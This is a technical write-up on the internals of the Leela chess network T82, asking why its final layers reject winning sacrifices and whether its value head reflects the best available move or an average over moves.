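These tests are the most direct evidence so far that Leela represents what follows a move it rejects, and that the move's score depends on it. When two moves are nearly tied, a change in the correct move's log odds could come from a change in the rival's logit. This is less of a concern here because the link in L12H12 carries information to the square where the correct move lands, and only two later attention layers could pass it on to a rival's squares.

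The evidence still covers only an unusual kind of rejected move, one that wins and that ranked first in some layer. T82 may compute much less about a move that is bad or that never ranked near first.

### The last step favors another move

After layer 13, the correct move ranks first in 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The last layer's attention step raises this to 63.4%, so the information it adds favors the solution on balance. The feed-forward step that follows displaces the correct move in all of that 63.4%, which makes it the most common place for the reversal. In the other 36.6%, the move has already lost first place before that step.

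A move can lose first place because its own logit falls or because a rival's logit rises. Sandmann and colleagues published complete move lists for six forgotten puzzles, which make it possible to separate the two causes. The next table shows how far the last layer shifts each move's logit relative to the median legal move in the same position.

| Correct move | Move T82 plays | Shift of the correct move | Shift of the played move |
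|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes f1 | Queen to c8 | −0.4 | +4.0 |
| Rook takes g7 | King to f1 | +0.3 | +1.4 |
| Pawn to g5 | Queen to d3 | −0.9 | +1.2 |
| Queen takes c8 | Queen takes a7 | −0.5 | +1.1 |
| Rook takes g4 | Rook to f1 | −1.6 | +0.9 |
| Queen takes b1 | Pawn to b5 | −0.6 | +1.3 |

The played move gains in all six puzzles, and in five of them its gain is larger than the correct move's loss. In the second puzzle, the correct move also gains a little. The last layer mostly raises an alternative in these positions, although the word "override" suggests that it lowers the correct move.

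T82 chooses well among the alternatives, although a far better move exists. In five of the six puzzles, it plays the move that Stockfish rates second, behind only the solution. In the f1 puzzle, it plays the retreat to c8, which is the fourth best alternative and half a pawn worse than the best alternative. In the puzzle with the rook capture on g7, T82's four most probable alternatives are also Stockfish's four best, in the same order.

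If the last layer simply favored quiet moves, we wouldn't expect it to pick out the best of the two dozen or so available. Its numbers seem to track how good the ordinary moves are, at least near the top of the list, but are far too low for the sacrifice. Six positions chosen as illustrations can't show how general this is, but the same comparison could be run on all 8,648 puzzles with only the move lists and an engine.

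### A preference for safe moves

Sandmann and colleagues propose that the late layers contain a learned preference for safe play, which overrides what look-ahead has found. To measure such preferences, they use terms from Stockfish 8's evaluation, such as king safety and threats. If *c* is one of these terms, *s* the current position and *sₘ* the position after move *m*, the *concept preference* of layer ℓ is

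$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\bigl[c(s_m)-c(s)\bigr]$$

where π with the subscript ℓ is the list of probabilities that the lens reads after that layer. The result is the average change in the term if someone drew a move from the list. Suppose a check raises the player's own threats by 50 hundredths of a pawn and a retreat lowers them by 10. A layer that gives the check 70% and the retreat 30% has a preference of 32. If a later layer reverses these probabilities, its preference is only 8.

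The team computed this for 10,000 positions from games between chess engines. The early and middle layers favor moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. From about layer 11 on, the lists shift toward moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

This shift alone doesn't show a bias. T82 plays much better after these layers than before them, and most checks and sacrifices in an ordinary position are bad, so a network that correctly rejected them would show the same trend. The measure also looks only one move ahead. It counts a sacrificed piece as a threat by the opponent as soon as the piece can be captured, but it may not count the mate that the sacrifice prepares. The team therefore needed an intervention to connect the preference to the forgotten puzzles.

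### Steering T82 toward risk

The intervention, called *steering*, adds a fixed vector to the activations. For each concept and layer, the team calculated which small change in the activations would raise the concept's preference at the output the most. They averaged this over 10,000 ordinary positions and all 64 squares, which gives one direction *v* of 768 numbers. They then replaced every square's vector *h* with

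$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar n\,v$$

where *v* has length 1, *n̄* is the average length of the activations in that layer, and α sets the strength and sign. The added vector is the same for every square and every position. It therefore contains no information about which move wins in a particular puzzle.

The best setting added the vector after layer 13 and made T82 less sensitive to the opponent's threats. When the team chose the strength on half of the 10,000 puzzles and tested it on the other half, T82's solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. At a fixed strength of α = −0.5, steering led T82 to solve 519 puzzles it had previously failed and to fail 129 it had previously solved. Steering also recovered 71.7% of the larger set of forgotten puzzles, which the team had not used to choose the setting. Random directions did clearly worse.

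This is good evidence that a general preference for caution contributes to the failures, but weaker evidence that steering removes an override. The same setting solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in the broader set (about 280), but also 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved (about 240). Almost half of the gain therefore came from positions where no middle layer ranked the solution first.

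The simplest explanation is that steering makes bold moves more probable everywhere, and bold moves are often right in puzzles. The network may also have partly worked out some of the unsolved lines without ever ranking their first moves first. Either way, the difference between 62.4% and 34.4% still suggests that the forgotten solutions were closer to being ranked first. Some difference was likely anyway, because a puzzle counted as forgotten only if the network had ranked the right move first at least once.

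The team checked whether the direction merely promotes checks, captures and sacrifices. They measured how well each of 31 Stockfish concepts separates these types of move from other candidates. Concepts that separated them better were also moderately better at recovering forgotten puzzles (correlation 0.45). But three of the four safety concepts recovered more than this relationship predicts, by 1.7 to 3.2 times the typical deviation. The fourth, the safety of the player's own king, was only slightly above the prediction. The type of move therefore seems to explain only part of the effect.

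Steering also works as early as layer 2. Adding a vector there that makes T82 give more weight to exposing the opponent's king raised the share of solved puzzles to 92.1%. In the 240 forgotten puzzles that this recovered, the correct move's probability hardly changed in the middle layers, and about three quarters of the move's gain in log odds appeared in the final layer. So the vector mainly changes how the final layer treats a solution that was already there, rather than helping T82 find it.

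### What the training search would have preferred

The policy head learned to predict how a search distributes its visits. If that search also missed the sacrifices, T82 would be reproducing its training target correctly. To check whether the search missed them, Sandmann and colleagues ran it on each puzzle with the settings used to generate T82's training data.

On forgotten puzzles, the search gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of its visits, and the correct move had the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. Without search, T82 gives that move a median probability of 15.9%. The search succeeds because it tries the correct move and evaluates the resulting position, which T82's value head rates above the position after T82's chosen move in 97.0% of the puzzles. These exact positions probably never occurred in training, since training on them would have pushed T82 toward the solution.

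The settings also treat every untried move in the position where each search starts as a certain win, so in practice each legal move gets at least one visit, however low its prior. The median search stopped after 861 visits, so one visit is about 0.12% of the target. T82's targets therefore stayed above zero even for neglected moves, which helps explain why the output rarely gives any legal move much less than 0.2%.

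The team compared the output and the list after layer 13 with this training target, using the cross-entropy that T82 was trained to minimize.

| Puzzles | After layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 1.716 | 2.223 |
| Solved | 1.026 | 0.523 |

Lower numbers are better, so the final layer makes the network worse on forgotten puzzles and better on solved ones, by about the same amount. Because there are far more solved puzzles, the final layer still lowers the average loss across both sets by about 0.23, which helps explain why training keeps it.

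The result for forgotten puzzles follows partly from how the team selected them. In each one, the output was wrong and an earlier layer was right, so an earlier layer should look better on them even if the last layer made only random errors. However, sacrifices are overrepresented and steering succeeded, which is evidence against random errors.

### A bias or a comparison?

T82 would never reject a forced mate for a losing retreat if its last layer compared accurate values. It could still make that choice by comparing values if its value for the sacrifice was wrong. Another possible explanation is a bias that makes risky moves less likely to be chosen, or safe ones more likely, without comparing their values.

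The attention head that Litman found in Maia-3, which lowers the logits of aimless knight moves, is a precedent for a bias against one kind of move. Steering points in the same direction, because a vector that is identical on all squares can undo most of the reversals. The policy head makes it easy to see how. Suppose that steering adds a vector *a* to every source vector *u* and a vector *b* to every target vector *w*. The logit of a move from *s* to *t* becomes

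$$(u_s+a)\cdot(w_t+b) = u_s\cdot w_t + a\cdot w_t + u_s\cdot b + a\cdot b$$

The last term is the same for all moves, so it cancels in the softmax. The two middle terms depend only on the move's own squares. Steering can therefore raise the score of every move whose squares are marked as risky, without comparing moves. This is a simplification, because the head has a nonlinear layer before these vectors, and a vector added after layer 13 still passes through the final layer. Even if steering can repair the reversal without a comparison, the reversal itself could still involve one.

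The feed-forward step that completes most reversals can't compare moves on different squares. It could apply the result of an earlier comparison if attention had already carried that result to those squares. But it could also lift the best quiet move above the sacrifice using only scores that T82 computed independently for each move.

Besides a fixed penalty on sacrifices, another possible bias is that the network may discount what its look-ahead finds because that look-ahead is unreliable. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 sacrifices of a certain type work in ordinary games. If look-ahead flags as sound 90% of the sacrifices that work and 5% of those that don't, it flags 18 good sacrifices and 49 bad ones. A flagged sacrifice then works only 27% of the time, so the network should usually play something else. In a puzzle collection the sacrifice nearly always works, so the same caution looks like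 a mistake. Sandmann and colleagues similarly describe the preference as a habit that is sensible in training but carries over to positions where it is wrong.

To help tell these possibilities apart, a researcher could collect positions where layer 13 favors an unsound sacrifice that the output rejects, and compare them with the forgotten puzzles. A penalty based only on the type of move would lower the logits of sound and unsound sacrifices equally. If T82 weighs its look-ahead against experience, it should lower the sound ones less. If it also compares the sacrifice with the best quiet move, weakening that move should raise the sacrifice's logit relative to unrelated moves.

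Sandmann and colleagues state that they haven't traced how the network implements the preference, so no circuit is known for any of these possibilities. On the present evidence, separate scores with a discount for risk explain the forgotten puzzles at least as well as a comparison does, and they require a simpler mechanism.

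## Does Leela's verdict on a position reflect its best available move?

A chess position is worth as much as its best move. If White can force mate, the position is won for White, however bad White's other moves are. So if Leela valued each move accurately and took the highest value, the value head's evaluation of the position should equal that value. Anyone can check this from the network's ordinary outputs, without probes or interventions.

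### One pass against forty-one

Let *v*(*s*) be the value head's win probability minus its loss probability for position *s*, from the side of the player to move. It ranges from −1 to +1. After a move *m* it is the opponent's turn in the new position *sₘ*, so that verdict needs a change of sign. The test is whether

$$v(s) = \max_m\,\bigl[-v(s_m)\bigr]$$

The left side takes one pass through the network, and the right side takes another pass for each legal move, run on the position after that move.

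T82's value head fails this test almost as badly as possible on Lichess puzzle ANklq, the one with the queen capture on f1. Black has 41 legal moves, and the capture forces mate. Sandmann and colleagues report that before Black moves, the value head gives Black a 1.4% chance of winning and a 96.0% chance of losing. After the capture, it gives Black a 99.8% chance of winning. The left side of the equation is therefore −0.95 and the right side is +1.00. None of the other 40 moves raises Black's winning chance above 0.3%.

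This is one of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, where the correct move ranks first in a middle layer but not at the output. In 97.0% of them, the value head rates the position after the correct move higher than the position after T82's chosen move. Those ratings come from two extra passes, each run after an experimenter has made the move, so they don't show that T82 rated the sacrifice as better when it rejected it. When T82 gets only the original position, its value head doesn't rate it as winning, and its policy head doesn't choose the winning move. Sandmann and colleagues also note that the two heads don't contradict each other on the same input.

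T82 may still compare moves despite this failure. Before the capture, its 15 layers would have to cover 41 moves, whereas afterward they can all work on a single position, so any values computed before the capture would be much rougher. T82 could take the maximum of those rough values and still get −0.95 if its value for the sacrifice was far too low. The test rules out only a maximum over values as accurate as those the value head gives one move later.

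### An average over moves fits better

The way T82 was trained gives a reason to expect something other than a maximum. The value head learned to predict the results of training games, and in those games the program drew its moves at random according to their visit shares, so it sometimes played inferior ones. The ideal prediction is then an average over the moves, weighted by how likely each is to be played:

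$$v(s) = \sum_m \pi(m)\,\bigl[-v(s_m)\bigr]$$

This is a form of the *Bellman equation*, which relates the value of a situation to the values of the situations that follow it. Sandmann and colleagues tested it using T82's move probabilities as the weights π. The table shows mean win probabilities for the player to move.

| Puzzles | Verdict on the position | Average over T82's own moves | After the correct move |
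|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 21.6% | 23.0% | 75.6% |
| Solved | 63.0% | 70.4% | 88.6% |

The best available move must score at least as high as the correct one, so Leela's verdict is at least 54 percentage points below the best move's score in forgotten puzzles and at least 25 points below it in solved ones. The verdict is within 1.4 points of the moves' average score in forgotten puzzles and within 7.4 points in solved ones. In the forgotten puzzles, the correct move contributes 56% of that average, and T82 still gives it a mean probability of 16.9%.

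In the training games, however, the program picked moves by search, not directly from the raw policy head. The search gives the correct move 93.1% of its visits in forgotten puzzles. Weighting the moves by visits would give an average of about 70% (0.931 × 75.6%) even if every other move lost. T82's evaluation of 21.6% therefore poorly predicts how the training program would have done from these positions. It matches the result expected from the weaker play of T82's policy head.

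The match also holds only on average. Sandmann and colleagues published the move probabilities and the verdicts after every move for six forgotten puzzles, which is enough to calculate the average for each one:

| Correct move | Verdict on the position | Average over T82's own moves | After the correct move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes f1 | 1.4% | 6.0% | 99.8% |
| Rook takes g7 | 20.0% | 32.0% | 99.5% |
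| Pawn to g5 | 1.8% | 11.6% | 98.3% |
| Queen takes c8 | 12.3% | 28.9% | 100.0% |
| Rook takes g4 | 4.5% | 12.5% | 97.9% |
| Queen takes b1 | 8.3% | 35.8% | 99.3% |

In all six puzzles, the verdict is well below even the average over the moves, which is 1.6 to 6.4 times as high. The two nearly agree over the full set, so other puzzles must offset these six. If T82 computed its verdict by averaging over its moves, we would expect the two to be closer in individual positions.

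A simpler explanation is that the policy and value heads both take the same body's output as input. If that output contains partial evidence that a sacrifice works, the policy head will give the sacrifice some probability and the value head will give the player some chance of winning. The two numbers would then roughly agree, even if neither head used the other's result and the network computed no sum over moves.

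The choice of positions also makes the gap to the maximum look larger. A value head that can't distinguish sound sacrifices from unsound ones should predict the average result of both, just as the policy head should. Nearly all the sacrifices in a puzzle collection are sound, so the value head's predictions there look far too low even if it is right on average across all sacrifices.

### Ordinary games

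Positions from ordinary games are mostly free of this selection. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) ran a nearly identical test on 400,000 of them in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They compared Leela's verdict before and after its recommended move, on the same scale from −1 to +1, and varied how many positions the engine could evaluate. When Leela evaluates only one position, it does no search, so the result depends on the network alone.

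| Gap between the two verdicts | No search | 400 evaluations | 3,200 evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 0.1 | 32.9% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| More than 0.25 | 11.2% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| More than 0.5 | 3.2% | 0.03% | less than 0.01% |
| More than 1.0 | 0.5% | less than 0.01% | 0% |

Without search, Leela's value for a position matches the value of its best move to within 0.1 in about two thirds of the positions. This is weak evidence that the network takes a maximum over the moves, because many ordinary positions offer several moves of similar value. In those positions, the best move, the average move and a general impression of the board all give about the same number.

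The failures are also ambiguous, because the recommended move may not be the one that leads to the best verdict. A large gap can mean that the first verdict didn't reflect a strong move, or that the recommended move is a blunder. In one example with search, Leela's recommended rook move reduced Black's winning chances from 68% to 0% because it allowed a mating attack. Fluri and colleagues counted absolute differences, which combine the two cases. Signed differences would separate them, since the verdict rises in the first case and falls in the second.

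They also tested positions with only one legal move, which would make a useful baseline. With one move, the maximum and the average are the same, so any gap must come from the network evaluating the board differently once the move has been made. At 400 evaluations, the gap was above 0.1 in 0.4% of these positions, compared with 2.6% for recommended moves. Running both checks without search would show how much of the 32.9% is related to a choice between moves.

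AlphaZero's training adds the value head's error to the policy head's error, with no term that directly requires the two heads to agree. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, studied agreement between the heads in small AlphaZero networks for games such as tic-tac-toe, where they could compare every value prediction with the true result. Their program played perfectly with search, yet in many positions the policy head picked a winning move while the value head predicted a loss. The value errors were largest in positions that the program had rarely or never reached in training.

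Grupen and colleagues also measured the mismatch, but their measure exaggerates it. It turns the verdicts after each move into probabilities with a softmax. Because verdicts range from −1 to +1, a certain win gets only *e*² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of a certain loss. With one winning move and eight losing ones, perfect verdicts give the winning move just 48%, so a policy head that always plays it counts as misaligned. This probably explains why a network trained on random starting positions scored worse than the standard one, even though it evaluated nearly all positions correctly.

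The individual examples don't depend on that measure. They show that a small network can choose the right move even when its verdict on the position doesn't match. If Leela does this too, a low verdict alongside a correct move is only weak evidence about how Leela found the move.

### Does finding the mate raise the verdict?

Such low verdicts were the basis of a 2024 test by the forum commenter who argued that Leela recognizes patterns spanning several moves instead of looking ahead. If Leela plays the first move of a mate because it has worked out the mate, its win probability should be high, but if a familiar pattern suggested the move, the probability could stay moderate or low.

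The commenter used composed chess problems, which are designed to be hard to guess and look unlike positions from games. The commenter started with 193,704 problems, removed those with invented rules, and checked the solutions with Stockfish, which left 54,424. Many of these were useless for the test because White was winning anyway and only had to find the fastest mate. The final set contained the 1,895 problems with a single winning move, including 1,274 in which White mates in fewer than ten turns.

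Leela found the first move in slightly more than half of the 1,895 problems. In the mating problems, its predicted win probability was about 40% when it found the move and about 30% when it did not. The 40% figure hardly changed with the length of the mate. Leela also solved long mates more often than short ones, whereas a player who calculates should find long ones harder. Its win probability depended heavily on material. Even among the problems it solved, the average dropped to zero when White was far enough behind in material.

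The commenter concluded that deliberate calculation can't be a substantial part of Leela's skill, but accepted that the results also fit a mixture in which Leela relies mostly on patterns and look-ahead occasionally helps. The result on length is the weakest part of the case against calculation, because the first moves of long mates may just be easier to guess. As the commenter noted, the author of a short problem has to put the surprise into the first move, while a long problem leaves room for surprises later.

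Jenner replied that these problems are probably so hard that Leela often finds the first move partly by luck, because it looks natural, without having grasped why it wins. His own team had used its weak-network filter to exclude such cases. He made several predictions about the composed problems:

- The look-ahead experiments would show smaller effects on them.
- The weak network would give the correct first moves a noticeable probability.
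- Leela would be less confident than on his team's puzzles.
- Leela would often get later moves wrong even after finding the first one.

He offered to test these if the commenter shared the problems. The commenter had considered the same filter but expected people to object that removing the problems a weak network solves might leave a set that is unfairly hard for networks in general.

The two disagreed less than it first seemed. Jenner thought it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength and expected most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns. He objected mainly to the claim that the test had ruled out a larger role. The commenter was arguing against a narrower idea than look-ahead, that Leela deliberately searches through possible outcomes, and proposed another test of it by retraining Leela on *helpmates*, problems in which both sides cooperate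 to reach mate. A general algorithm should carry over to this task, while stored patterns would be of little use. Jenner expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than a new network would, but mostly because of pattern-like knowledge, so fast learning wouldn't settle the question.

Sandmann and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence, since their puzzles passed the kind of filter that Jenner wanted. T82's mean win probability was 63.0% on the puzzles it solved and 21.6% on the forgotten ones, a gap of 41 points, compared with about 10 in the composed problems. Finding the first move is much more closely associated with a high win probability when that move is hard to guess, as Jenner's explanation implies. Some of the gap must come from the positions themselves, because the win probabilities differ by 13 points even after the correct move.

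The consistency test is also incomplete for the composed problems, because it lacks Leela's verdict on the position after the winning move. A verdict of 40% before the move could mean that Leela finds the winning move without using that move's value. Or Leela might misjudge these unusual positions even after the winning move is played, in which case there was no accurate value to use. Running the network once more for each solved problem, on the position after its first move, would distinguish between these explanations.

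### Two ways to win

Jenner told Filan about an unpublished trial that suggests the opposite. His team set up a few positions with two moves that each start a mating sequence. Intervening on one of the moves inside the network left the verdict high. When they intervened on both, the verdict fell by more than the two separate drops combined, and the network no longer predicted a win. Jenner compared this to a logical "or" or a maximum, since either move is enough to win.

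A maximum over moves would produce this result, but so would at least two other mechanisms, including an average weighted by the policy head's probabilities. If the intervention on the first move shifts probability to the second, this average stays high because the second move also wins.

The other is simple addition. Suppose each mating sequence adds 3 to the log odds of winning, which would be −1 without either:

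| Mechanism | Both intact | One disrupted | Both disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, log odds | 5 | 2 | −1 |
| Addition, win probability | 99% | 88% | 27% |
| Maximum, log odds | 5 | 5 | −1 |
| Maximum, win probability | 99% | 99% | 27% |

Under addition, the first disruption causes a drop of 11 percentage points and the second a further 61, although the network treats both sequences alike and never compares them. Disrupting both therefore causes a drop far larger than twice the drop from disrupting one. The log odds fall in two equal steps under addition but in a single step under a maximum, so they can be used to tell the two apart.

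Jenner said the team tried this briefly, and there are no published numbers or controls. The two sequences in each position also ended in much the same way. A single internal feature for "mate is possible here", which either first move could activate, would behave like an "or" without giving either move a value. The trial justifies a proper experiment, but it is weak evidence against the other results.

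The team didn't expand it because they had no easy way to find many suitable positions. Filan wondered whether the tags on Lichess puzzles could help, but Jenner thought they mostly describe geometric motifs. Lichess puzzles are also a poor source because each has only one good move. A large set of engine evaluations for every legal move would work better. A program could search it for positions with exactly two winning moves that use different pieces and lead to follow-ups on different squares and different final mates. The experimenter would patch the follow-up square of one line, then the other, then both, and record the log odds of a win each time. Patching random pairs of squares would show how much of the drop comes from general damage.

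A position with two good moves of unequal value would be an even better test, because it can show whether the value head outputs the maximum of the two values or their average. Suppose one move leads to a verdict of +0.95 and the other to +0.40, and Leela gives each a probability of 50%. If the value head outputs the maximum, its verdict is +0.95, and disrupting the weaker move changes nothing. If it outputs the average, its verdict is about +0.68, and disrupting the weaker move should raise the verdict towards +0.95, because the policy head's probability shifts to the better move.
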